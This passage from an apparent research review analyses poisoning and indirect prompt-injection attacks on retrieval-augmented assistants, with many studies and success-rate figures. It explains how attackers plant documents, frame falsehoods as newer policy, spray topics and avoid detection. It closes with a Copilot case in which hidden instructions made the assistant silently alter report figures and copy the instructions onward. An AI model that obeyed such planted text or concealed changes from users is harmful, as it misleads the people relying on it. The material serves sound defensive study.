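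An outsider may also lack the source document, since internal policies are usually not public, and might have to start from a similar policy at another company. Chen and colleagues tested an easier case, starting from a paraphrase of the true document, and the whole-document retrieval rate fell only from 40.2% to 38.6%. But a paraphrase keeps all the facts, which another company's policy wouldn't. Their document stores were also small, so for many questions the planted document may have had only one or two good documents to outrank.

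### A sample of stand-in questions

An attacker who doesn't want to pick a document can collect questions on many subjects and hope they resemble the ones users ask. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *POISONCRAFT*. Their attacker wants the assistant to recommend a particular website whatever the user asks. Each planted document contains an instruction to recommend the site, some common words and a tuned string.

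Shao and colleagues say that their attacker doesn't know the content, topic or intent of users' questions. But the attacker's stand-in questions are a random 20% of a benchmark's test set, and the researchers test the attack on the other 80%. This is rather like giving the attacker a fifth of the company's question log. The attacker can also inspect the retriever, and the planted documents equal 0.5% of the store, or about 13,400 documents for Natural Questions and 26,200 for HotpotQA.

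With the retriever Contriever, at least one planted document reached the top five results for 38% of the Natural Questions test questions and 98% of the HotpotQA ones. With SimCSE, another retriever, the rates were 17% and 71%. Shao and colleagues attribute the lower rates on Natural Questions to its more varied questions, which make a sample less useful for predicting the rest. When GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, the assistant recommended the website for 15% to 32% of all Natural Questions test questions. Those percentages already account for failed retrievals, so multiplying them by the retrieval rate would count those failures twice.

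Planting so many documents achieved almost nothing without the tuned strings. When Shao and colleagues removed the strings from the Natural Questions attack, leaving the instruction and the common words, the retrieval rate was below 0.1% even for the top 20 results. This supports the sceptics' claim about commands, at least for an attacker who can't tune the strings.

Tuning documents for a different embedding model from the one the assistant uses helped only a little. Shao and colleagues tested documents tuned for Contriever or SimCSE on three of OpenAI's embedding models. At least one of the documents reached the top 50 results for between 3% and 6% of questions. Few assistants read 50 passages, so the rate for the top five would probably be lower. MIRAGE's documents, written in ordinary prose, did far better on retrievers they weren't tuned for, though the test questions were always about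 the document the attack targeted.

The attack on Natural Questions also worked better on music, sport and entertainment than on science, economics and literature. The number of stand-in questions doesn't explain this, since the attacker had 83 about science and only 32 about music. Shao and colleagues suspect that questions on the easier subjects share more words with the planted text. Workplace questions may be more like those on the harder subjects, but nobody has tested this attack on a company's question log.

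### One long mail on many subjects

The EchoLeak email covers many subjects more simply, by including separate passages on likely workplace topics. The researchers who found the flaw called this RAG spraying. Each chunk of the email gets its own embedding, so one message can do the job of several planted passages.

When the system embeds each passage of an email separately, a passage about leave can closely match questions about leave without also having to resemble questions about printers. A single embedding for the whole email would have to represent all the topics together and might not closely match questions about any of them. Each passage has to contain the attacker's instructions, because the retriever may return only one of them.

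Ben-Tov and Sharif came close to measuring how well such an attack works in a demonstration on Open WebUI, a popular chat application. They kept its default settings and used the seven Harry Potter books as the document store. Through the first book they scattered ten GASLITE passages, each combining the same hostile remark about Harry with a tuned string. When the application split the book into chunks as usual, it often put a planted passage in the same chunk as part of the novel. Even so, the retriever placed at least one planted passage in the top three for 13 of 20 questions, and 7 of the 20 answers took a negative view of Harry. When they scattered the remark without the tuned strings, the retriever returned it for only one question, and none of the answers were negative.

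The attacker had tuned those passages on web searches about Harry Potter rather than on the 20 test questions, so they faced some of an outsider's uncertainty about what users would ask, but they knew the embedding model. Their passages also had weak competition, because the questions asked for opinions, such as whether Harry is egotistic, and a novel rarely answers such questions directly. A staff handbook would compete more strongly on a question about leave, because it usually answers such questions directly.

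Spraying suits an attacker who wants to steal data, because it doesn't matter which question retrieves the email. Suppose an employee asks 30 questions a month, the email covers the subjects of 20% of them, and a planted passage reaches the top $k$ for half of those. The email would then be retrieved three times a month on average. If the questions were independent, the chance of at least one retrieval would be $1-0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. An attacker who needs to change the answer to one particular question gains much less, because passages on other subjects don't help.

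### Trigger words

Other attackers try to tune a document so that the retriever returns it only when a question contains a chosen trigger word. The best-known example is *Phantom* (2024), by Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues. An attacker who wants to affect only questions about one product could use the product's name as the trigger.

A trigger word works only if users type it. An outsider can reasonably expect employees to mention a well-known supplier or software package, but the document won't be retrieved for anyone who writes "the expenses tool" instead of the software's name. If employees ask 40 questions a month about supplier payments and a quarter of them contain the trigger, the document can affect at most ten.

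Ben-Tov and Sharif also chose questions by a shared noun, so their results for subjects give a rough idea of how well ordinary trigger words might work. With ten passages, the retrieval rate averaged between 27% and 100%, depending on the embedding model. Questions that share a word evidently don't all fall in the same region of the embedding space. For example, "mortgage" appears in questions about interest rates, legal terms and the history of a bank.

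Some attacks instead work only if someone adds a rare string to the user's question, which a write-only attacker can't do. Papers sometimes disagree about which attacks require this. Chen and colleagues list BadRAG among the attacks that require tampering with the question, while Shao and colleagues say the attacker doesn't need to tamper with it but does need to know the topic. Anyone assessing such an attack should check whether the trigger is a word that employees already use.

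### Unwanted retrievals

An attacker whose document is retrieved for more questions also runs a greater risk of discovery. If an assistant cites a supplier's email in answer to a question about parental leave, the employee may open the email and report it. A GASLITE passage would look especially odd, because its tuned string is mostly nonsense. The company could also notice in its logs that one document is retrieved for many unrelated questions.

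Suppose each unwanted retrieval, meaning one for a question that didn't interest the attacker, has a 1% chance of leading to a report. A narrowly aimed document with 20 unwanted retrievals a month would have about an 82% chance of going unreported that month, since $0.99^{20}\approx0.82$. A set of planted documents that turned up for 10% of 5,000 monthly questions, with almost all of those retrievals unwanted, would have less than a 1% chance.

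How much steering matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to change a supplier's account number may need the false document to stay in place until the next large payment, which could be months away, so they have good reason to target a narrow set of questions and accept fewer retrievals. Someone who wants to steal a password may need only one retrieval, and the password may already be stolen by the time an employee reports the strange email.

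The published tests mostly don't measure this risk. Chen and colleagues asked no unrelated questions, so they couldn't see how often those questions would retrieve a planted document. Shao and colleagues wanted every question to retrieve their documents, so they counted every retrieval as a success. A company would probably notice thousands of nonsensical documents that all recommended the same website.

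## Whether the assistant believes a false document when true ones are present

Once the retriever has returned a planted document, the model usually reads it alongside genuine passages, some of which may contradict it. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* says that models tend to favour what they learned in training, or the genuine passages, over a passage that contradicts them. Zhurekbay and colleagues say that models often follow a passage that contradicts their training if it is coherent and sounds authoritative. Both cite the same 2024 work by Xie and colleagues. Their claims seem to conflict but can both be true, because a model that accepts a false passage on its own may reject it when other passages contradict it.

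### What sways a model between two accounts

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on facts that none of them could have learned in training. They used invented people, organisations, buildings and products. Each model read two tables about the same invented subject that differed in one detail, such as the location of a firm's headquarters, and had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far this changed the choice:

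$$\text{source preference}=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

Here $P(A)$ is the probability the model gives to version A. If naming the sources raises $P(A)$ from 50% to 60%, the preference is 10 percentage points.

Every model preferred a version with a source to one without. When both versions had sources, the models generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favored newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. The only evidence of a source was its label, which an attacker can fake by typing a department's name at the top of a document.

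Repetition mattered more than the source. When two social media accounts gave the same version in separate tables, all 13 models preferred it to the government's version. When a single table listed both accounts as its sources, the models preferred the government's version. When one account's table appeared twice, they preferred the repeated version, although it had no additional source. The models evidently responded more to repeated text than to the number of independent sources. Telling them to judge credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it.

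An attacker who gets two copies of a claim into the top $k$ may therefore gain more than one who invents an impressive source. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar attack that plants five documents for each question. Each document has a different rhetorical role, and the attacker can make much of the text harmless, so the documents support one another without being obvious copies. Repetition can also work against an attacker, since a company may state the true rule in a handbook, an FAQ and a training slide.

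The models seldom declined to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, even though nothing in the tables showed which answer was right. These were multiple-choice tests with two tidy tables, and the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to a current assistant that writes full answers. The experiment also didn't test the effect of dates, and the evidence on that comes from attacks that present a falsehood as newer than the truth.

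### Adding more true passages

Standard benchmarks often contain very little evidence for the right answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that for most of their Natural Questions examples, only one of the top five passages supported the right answer. To test attacks when more correct evidence was present, they added either 5 or 30 correct passages per target question to five question sets, then ran 13 attacks with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

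CorruptRAG-AK, a version of the CorruptRAG attack mentioned earlier, held up best. Its planted text says that sources giving the correct answer are out of date and that newer data support the false one. The table compares it with the black-box version of *PoisonedRAG*, whose text only supports the false answer. Both attackers planted five texts per question.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG success, standard store | 5 correct passages added | 30 added | CorruptRAG-AK success, standard store | 5 correct passages added | 30 added |
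|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia articles) | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

The fall doesn't measure disbelief alone, because the model also received fewer false passages as true ones displaced them. On Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AK's texts filled 95% of the top five retrieval places with the standard store, 40% after the researchers added 5 correct passages, and 17% after they added 30.

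When the model also had true passages to read, a false text that explained them away (CorruptRAG-AK) succeeded far more often than one that only contradicted them (*PoisonedRAG*). With 5 correct passages added to Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded for 50% of questions and *PoisonedRAG* for 11%, even though *PoisonedRAG* texts filled slightly more of the top five places, 48% against 40%.

Any five pages that mention a rule may not give a company the same protection. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the extra passages and put the target question at the top of each, as many attackers do to get their texts retrieved. Ordinary policy pages don't begin with the employee's exact question.

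The quality of the attacker's writing also matters. *PoisonedRAG*'s success on the standard Natural Questions store rose from 62% to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the false passages instead of GPT-4o-mini, while the answering model stayed the same. Of the ten answering models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted these attacks much better than the others.

### One planted document in four designs

Most of these tests use an assistant that searches once and reads the results once. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared this design with three others, all using GPT-5-mini. Korn planted one CorruptRAG-AK document for each of 921 Natural Questions examples for which a genuine passage with the answer ranked in the top ten.

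In the agentic design, the model chooses what to search for and can search again. The debate design gives each of ten retrieved passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue over several rounds, and another copy writes the final answer. The recursive design collects every passage from every article the search finds, typically about 2,600 passages, and the model writes code to inspect and compare them in portions.

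| Design | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success | Wrong answers under attack, out of 921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 81.9% | 668 |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 14 |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 43.8% | 270 |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 269 |

The success rates cover only the questions that each design answered correctly without an attack. They include many replies that gave both the true and the false answer without choosing, which the last column excludes. The recursive design looks much safer than the agentic one by success rate, but the two gave almost the same number of wrong answers, and the agentic design more often gave both answers.

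The debate design was undecided most of the time, and it failed to give a definite answer to 41% of questions even when nobody was attacking it. Its low count of 14 wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that it resists attack. Korn warns that his version differs from the original system and performs worse, which makes it a poor basis for judging debate in general.

He suggests that the agentic design does better than the plain one because the model can look for corroboration, which works like an informal majority vote. When the attack succeeded, 63% of the agentic design's wrong answers repeated the planted text's language about outdated sources or newer data, compared with 34% for the plain design. He offers two possible explanations for the recursive design's results. One false passage among 2,600 may influence the model less than one among ten, or comparing passages by code may produce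 better judgements. His experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The recursive design is also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per answer, compared with 11.0 for the agentic design and 6.4 for the plain one.

Korn also planted ordinary false passages, written in the style of the genuine ones, with no claim that other sources were wrong and no copy of the question to help retrieval. This allowed him to divide CorruptRAG-AK's advantage into two parts. One comes from being retrieved more often. The other comes from the wording, which he measured on questions where the retriever returned both kinds of document in their separate tests. For the plain design, in percentage points,

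$$\underbrace{50.2}_{\text{total advantage}}=\underbrace{18.0}_{\text{retrieval}}+\underbrace{32.2}_{\text{wording}}$$

Wording accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points in the agentic design but made no measurable difference in the debate design. Korn thinks the debate may remove the persuasive language before the final answer, but that design still had trouble identifying which claim was true.

Users would rarely have learned that the sources disagreed. After allowing for errors by the model that graded the replies, Korn estimates that the plain design gave the right answer and pointed out the conflict in only 3% to 4% of cases. In all four designs, questions with short answers were the most likely to be vulnerable. Many facts that a company would want to protect, such as an account number or a payment deadline, are short.

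### Texts that argue with the correct answer

Zhurekbay and colleagues designed DenialRAG to test whether it matters if a false document mentions the correct answer, which an attacker might expect to remind the model of that answer. The DenialRAG passage states the false answer, then names the correct one and gives a reason why earlier sources supposedly got it wrong.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested DenialRAG on eight models, using 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The assistant had answered all of these correctly without an attack. The attack succeeded on an average of 83.5% of questions with the four cheaper models and 53.2% with the four stronger ones. Like Zou and colleagues, they counted any reply that contained the false answer as a success, so the true rates may be lower.

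Removing the denial lowered the passage's average success rate from 75% to 58% across the four models used for this test and the three question sets. A passage that disputed earlier sources without naming the correct answer succeeded about 67% of the time, so it kept about half the benefit of the denial. A write-only attacker would often be limited to this vaguer version, because they wouldn't know the company's current rule.

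Adding more search results alongside the planted passage did little to weaken the attack. On two small models, it succeeded 83% to 93% of the time whether the assistant read one passage or 20. In a standard store, most additional results don't contain the right answer, so they don't contradict the false one. The extra passages in the enlarged stores were different, which explains why the two sets of results seem to conflict.

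CorruptRAG-AK worked better than DenialRAG against stronger models. Its average success rate fell only from 76.5% on the cheaper models to 64.7% on the stronger ones. On GPT-5.5, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the question set, and DenialRAG on 31% to 44%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but can't easily rule out that the facts have changed since then.

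### Texts that present the falsehood as news

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PURPOSE*, built an attack around this weakness. The attacker asks a public language model what it knows about the target question, then invents a recent event that fits those facts but changes the answer. For example, to mislead people about who runs a company, the attacker would plant a document reporting that a new chief executive had taken over, which is consistent with everything the model knows about the previous one. The document attributes the event to an official-sounding source. Lu and colleagues' correction notices similarly rely on invented events.

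Wang and colleagues tested PURPOSE on assistants with an extra step for handling contradictions. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and reconcile that with the retrieved passages. FaithfulRAG uses the model's knowledge to check individual facts. MADAM-RAG is the debate design that Korn adapted. The tests covered 45 combinations of five models, three question sets and these three methods. PURPOSE had the highest success rate in 35 of them, and on average it beat the strongest earlier attack in the comparison by 9.7 percentage points.

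*PoisonedRAG*'s texts reached the top five at least as often as PURPOSE's on every question set, so better retrieval doesn't explain PURPOSE's lead. The next table shows how often PURPOSE succeeded when its texts were retrieved, averaged over the five models. Successes include replies that treated both answers as plausible.

| How the assistant handles contradictions | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
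|---|---|---|---|
| No extra step | 87.7% | 88.0% | 84.9% |
| AstuteRAG | 45.1% | 45.6% | 38.1% |
| FaithfulRAG | 94.7% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| MADAM-RAG | 46.7% | 32.4% | 31.5% |

FaithfulRAG gave no protection on average. AstuteRAG helped more with some models than with others. On Natural Questions, it cut the attack's end-to-end success rate from 69% to 11% with GPT-5.2, but only from 82% to 61% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

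The count of 35 out of 45 leaves out CorruptRAG-AK, which Wang and colleagues tested separately on four of the models. With GPT-5.2 and AstuteRAG, CorruptRAG-AK beat PURPOSE on all three question sets, by 18% to 11%, 49% to 23% and 15% to 8%. PURPOSE did better in most of the other tests with a conflict-handling step. This suggests that an inventive story usually helps, but a blunt claim that older sources are out of date is sometimes enough.

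Apparent authority added less than the story did. On Natural Questions, naming specific authorities instead of referring to them vaguely raised success by one to eight points, depending on how the assistant handled contradictions. The attack also worked on facts that don't normally change. With no extra step, it succeeded on 84% of the Natural Questions examples about changeable facts and 79% of those about fixed ones. On MS-MARCO the gap was wider, at 79% and 49%. Company policies can change, and employees expect to hear about new versions.

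### A false payment policy beside three genuine ones

In an invented example, a company requires a second person to approve supplier payments above a certain amount. The current policy, from 2026, sets the limit at £5,000. Policies from 2022 and 2024 set it at £10,000, and nobody has deleted them. An attacker plants a document that gives the limit as £50,000, carries a later date than the current policy, and says it replaces all previous versions. An employee asks how much they can pay without a second approval, and the retriever returns all four documents.

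| What the assistant relies on | Answer it would give |
|---|---|
| The number of passages that agree | £10,000, which is out of date |
| The latest date in the text | £50,000, which is false |
| A claim to replace other versions | £50,000, unless the current policy makes a similar claim |
| An official-sounding source | No clear answer, because all four look official |
| What the model learned in training | No clear answer, because it never learned the company's limit |

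None of these cues reliably leads to £5,000. Going by the number of passages would produce a wrong answer even without an attacker, and going by the date would favour whoever writes the latest one. A real model combines such cues, and no study has measured how often it would give each answer in a case like this.

The old policies probably help the attacker. They show that the limit has changed before, which makes another change seem ordinary, and they leave the genuine documents split between two figures. The attacker can claim that a new limit replaces both figures without knowing either.

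Splitting documents into chunks may also help the attacker. The current policy might give its date and version number on the first page and the payment limit on the fourth, so the chunk that the model reads could have no date. An attacker can put a date, a payment limit and a claim to replace earlier versions in one short paragraph.

The company could improve its chances by deleting the old policies. It could also state the £5,000 limit on two other pages that employees use, such as a payments FAQ and a guide for new managers, so that three genuine passages contradict the false one. The results from the enlarged stores suggest that this would help, partly because the extra pages might push the planted document out of the top $k$. But somebody would have to update all three pages whenever the limit changed, and any page they missed would become another outdated document.

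Identifying the current policy depends mostly on records, kept outside its text, of who uploaded and approved each document. A basic RAG assistant doesn't pass those records to the model, so the model receives only four official-looking paragraphs.

### Facts the model never learned

An assistant may be easier to mislead about a company's private facts than about public ones, because the model has no prior knowledge of the private facts that would contradict a planted document. None of these studies compared the two directly, but several results support this inference.

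Korn notes that GPT-5-mini probably learned many of the Natural Questions answers in training. Some of its correct replies under attack may have come from memory, so he expects the attack to succeed more often on material the model has never seen. Zhurekbay and colleagues' explanation of why stronger models are more resistant also depends on those models having learned the right answer. So does much of AstuteRAG's protection, because it prompts the model for what it learned in training. A model would have nothing useful to supply about a private payment limit, so the fall from 69% to 11% with GPT-5.2 might largely disappear for such questions.

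Schuster and colleagues tested models on invented facts, which are the closest substitute for a company's private ones. The models had no prior knowledge of these facts, and they relied on labels and repeated text instead of declining to answer. MIRAGE's single-fact attack, once retrieved, also worked better on financial reports than on biomedical literature, possibly because models remember fewer of the figures in financial reports. But the two collections differ in many other ways, and the advantage disappeared when the attacker targeted whole documents.

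The attacker doesn't know the private facts either. PURPOSE needs a public model that knows something about the subject, and Wang and colleagues expect it to work less well on specialised topics. An outsider might name a form that the company doesn't use or an approver who left years ago. If other retrieved passages show the mistake, the model could detect it, and an employee who reads the source might notice it sooner.

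Training also teaches models how companies usually work. A policy that lets anyone change a supplier's bank details by email conflicts with common practice, so a model might flag it as doubtful without having seen the company's real rule. This helps much less with a bare value. If one document gives a supplier's account number as ending in 41 and another as ending in 87, nothing the model learned in training makes either more likely.

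## Whether the assistant obeys instructions found in a document

Unlike a false claim, a planted command works only if the model follows an instruction it found in a search result. In tests, the newest models from the leading developers usually refuse. But published attack success rates range from almost zero to over 90%, sometimes for the same model, because testers give their attackers very different advantages.

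### One sequence of text

The model reads its input as a single text, in which special markers show where the system prompt and the user's message begin. These markers are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to follow them. A model gives the system prompt more weight only because its developers trained it on many examples in which doing so was correct.

Markers in the model's input label who wrote each message. Careful developers strip these markers from documents, so an attacker can't forge one. The attacker can still write a heading in ordinary words that claims to come from the IT department. Simple RAG assistants make this deception easier by pasting retrieved chunks into the same message as the question. The marker then labels the whole message as the user's words, and the model has only layout and wording as clues that someone else wrote part of it.

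Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier discussion of prompt injection concerned users who typed hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an outsider could attack someone else's assistant by leaving instructions in a web page or email that the assistant would later read.

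"Not What You've Signed Up For" shows that an assistant can obey instructions hidden in the content it reads. It tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, code-completion tools, and purpose-built test applications. Hidden text in a web page made Bing Chat try to get users to reveal their real names. In the test applications, injected instructions made the assistant fetch further orders from a server, save the injection in its memory for later sessions, and email it to the user's contacts. The paper shows that these attacks are possible but doesn't report success rates. In the Bing tests, the assistant was already reading the hostile page, so the attack didn't depend on a search.

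### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers now train models to rank instructions by source. The operator's system prompt comes first and the user's request second, while text from a search, an email or a file has no authority of its own. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, its published report on testing the model, follows this ranking. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the card defines a direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and an indirect injection as hostile instructions in material that a tool supplies.

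Some instructions in documents are legitimate, such as those in a style guide. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction helps with the user's request or replaces it, and it can judge wrongly.

Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write injections that tried to extract sensitive information in realistic scenarios, then trained Gemini on those scenarios to ignore the injections and answer the original request. SecurityWeek reports that one attack's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. The attack tries many injections on the model, discards the failures and develops the promising ones. Both models are now old, but the result shows that training can help a great deal and still leave a persistent attacker more likely than not to succeed.

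An attacker who can only write to the document store is limited to indirect attacks, which remain harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attempts and 3.77% of indirect ones.

### Screening the text

The other main countermeasure is a classifier, separate software that examines text for injected instructions before the assistant acts on it. Google lists such classifiers among Gemini's defences. Microsoft inspects incoming mail and screens what Copilot reads, although The Hacker News notes that the Copilot classifiers may not be available in every scenario. Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes, which check tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

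Ordinary business documents contain many instructions about format, approval and sources, so a classifier that blocked everything resembling an instruction would also block many legitimate documents.

In Anthropic's hardest coding test, screening with probes cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 18% with Claude Opus 5, but only from 19% to 16% with Claude Sonnet 5. The probes apparently tended to miss the same attacks that got past Sonnet 5's own training. A company therefore can't estimate its protection by multiplying a model's failure rate by a classifier's failure rate, because the same well-disguised instruction may defeat both.

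### How often current models obey

How often a model obeys injected commands also depends heavily on the test. Opus 5 obeyed them in 0.4% of attempts in one test, 10% in another and 91% in a third.

The lowest figure comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios involving coding, tools and control of a computer screen, in which the attacker tries to steal data, destroy it, take over a system or move money. It uses 1,804 attacks that contestants wrote and that had worked on several models. The attacker can try more than one of these attacks but can't revise them for the model under test. With 15 attempts, the attacker's chance of success against Opus 5 rose to 4.8%.

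PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gave the middle figure. PromptArmor, a security company, takes attack chains found by its own researchers and uses them to build attacks, which it inserts into office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company promotes its high success rates, so it has a reason to prefer attacks that work.

The highest figure comes from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the same coding scenarios it uses for the test. The table gives results for the newest models with published figures. Claude ran without defences designed specifically for prompt injection, except possibly in PromptArmor's test.

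| Test and setting | Model | What the attacker could do | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark: coding, tools and computer screens | Claude Fable 5.1 | Use fixed attacks that had worked on several models | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% |
| Shade, older version: coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | Train on the test scenarios against earlier models | 200 per scenario | 9.3% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
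| Shade, stronger version: coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | Train for longer on the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Shade: computer screens | Claude Fable 5.1 | Optimise directly on the test cases | 200 per case | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 cases |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Reuse attacks developed on an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |
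| OpenAI's indirect tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | Use a model trained to find injections | Average over all attempts | 3.8% |
| PromptArmor: office tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | Use attacks generated from known attack chains | 5 | 2.4% |
| Same | Gemini 4 Argon | Same | 5 | 4.3% |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | Same | 5 | 7.6% |
| Same | Claude Fable 5.2 | Same | 5 | 10.0% |

The tool-use part of the Gray Swan benchmark is probably the most relevant to a RAG assistant, which receives documents from a search tool. Anthropic reports a 0.0% success rate for tool-use attacks against Fable 5.1, even with 15 attempts. Most of the benchmark's successful attacks were on computer screens. Results for OpenAI's models also differ by setting. NeuralTrust, another security company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness when injections arrived through connectors to outside services, but 0.910 when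 they arrived through function calls, which let a model run other software.

Companies that use weaker models face a much larger risk. In Anthropic's comparison, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. PromptArmor's test included newer rivals and ranked Fable 5.2 behind both Gemini 4 models and GPT-6 Astra, although only Gemini 4 Carbon's lead exceeds the margins of error. In the same test, attacks succeeded 50% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91% of the time against Grok 4.5. Newer versions can be much more robust. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, and PromptArmor measured attack success rates of 7.6% for Astra and 33.3% for Sol.

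A low score on fixed attacks can also go out of date. In July 2026 The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts. By September the figure was 4.8%, on a set with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Fable 5.1's coding results partly reflect the performance of an older model, which answers requests that safety classifiers flag as possibly related to hacking or biology. In the stronger Shade test, no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so all the successful attacks were on requests that the older model answered. The requests Fable 5.1 answered may have been easier cases, because the classifiers had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking. The distinction hardly matters to a company, since an employee can receive an answer from either model.

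These rates are closer to an attack's success rate once the assistant has retrieved the malicious text than to its end-to-end success rate. In the browser test, for example, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack.

They also mostly concern serious actions, such as stealing data or transferring money, which give good reason for suspicion. An instruction to favour one report over another, or to leave out a citation, looks much more like ordinary editing. RoyChowdhury and colleagues got Copilot to follow both kinds in 2024. A model could score close to zero on the Gray Swan benchmark while following such instructions fairly often.

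### What feedback is worth

An adaptive attacker revises an injection according to how the target responds. One of the attacks in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* uses a model to suggest injections and passes them to the target system, which returns a probability score. The attacker can use the score to tell whether a change helped even when the attack still fails, but a write-only attacker gets no such feedback.

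Shade's attacker also trains on the scenarios that Gray Swan uses for the test. This is like an outsider practising on a copy of a company's assistant with the same tools and tasks. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model and says real attackers usually lack both the knowledge and the many attempts. A write-only attacker lacks both, so the 57% figure probably greatly overstates what they could achieve against the same model.

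A write-only attacker can still practise on a system similar to the target, because many companies buy their language model from one of a few developers and anyone can pay to use the same model. Guessing the language model is therefore less of an obstacle than guessing the embedding model. The attacker can invent a plausible system prompt, write some likely questions and revise the document until it works on most of them.

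Anthropic's browser test gives some idea of how well such attacks transfer. The attackers developed their injections on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them unchanged on newer models. The injections succeeded in 6.0% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 2.6% on Fable 5.1 and 0.3% on Sonnet 5. None succeeded on Fable 5.1 when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, which also check the actions the model tries to take.

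The fixed and transferred attacks are therefore a better guide to a write-only attacker's success than Shade is. They suggest a success rate of zero to a few percent per reading for the most resistant models, and far more for weaker ones. The rate could be higher if a skilled attacker practises on the same model the assistant uses, or lower if the attacker misjudges what employees ask.

### One document, many readings

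A write-only attacker can't retry an attack at will, but employees may do it for them. If the assistant obeys a planted instruction with probability $p$ each time it reads it, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ readings is

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.01$ and $n=200$, this is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

| Chance per reading | 20 readings | 200 readings | 2,000 readings |
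|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Here $n$ counts only the times the planted text reaches the model. If the retriever returns it for half of the relevant questions, employees have to ask 400 of them for the model to read it 200 times. An attacker can increase $n$ by planting copies where different people's assistants will find them, or by sending the same email to many employees. Anthropic gives the example of an email that an attacker can send to a thousand inboxes without tailoring it to any recipient.

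The 87% figure depends heavily on treating attempts as independent, and real attempts are far from it. In the older Shade test, 2.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded when the model used extended reasoning. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would have broken almost every scenario, but Shade broke only 27 of 40. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas independent attempts would have passed 90% before the 15th.

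Some situations are harder to attack than others, and repeating an attempt doesn't change that. Suppose a planted document never works on the assistants at nine out of ten companies, but works on 10% of readings at the tenth. The average success rate across the ten companies is 1% per reading. But an attacker who plants the document at one of them at random has only about a 10% chance of any success in 200 readings, because that company is probably one of the nine where it never works.

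Variety therefore helps the attacker more than repetition does. Two hundred employees who ask different questions, with different passages in the results, give a planted document more real chances than one employee who asks the same question 200 times. Copies with different wording help for the same reason, but they also increase the chance that a classifier flags one or an employee reports one.

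### A Word document that copies its instructions

On July 28, 2026, Håkon Måløy disclosed an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the assistant produced the additional copies itself. In his demonstration, according to The Hacker News, a Word document contained instructions hidden in white text. When Copilot used the document as a source for a quarterly report, it halved every financial figure and then copied the instructions into the new report in white eight-point text. It did not tell the user about either change.

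The formatting hid the text only from people. According to Måløy, Word removes colour and font size before it sends a document to the language model, so the model reads white text on a white page like any other text, with no sign that the user can't see it. The instructions to copy and conceal the text were phrased as requirements for tracking sources and keeping the report readable.

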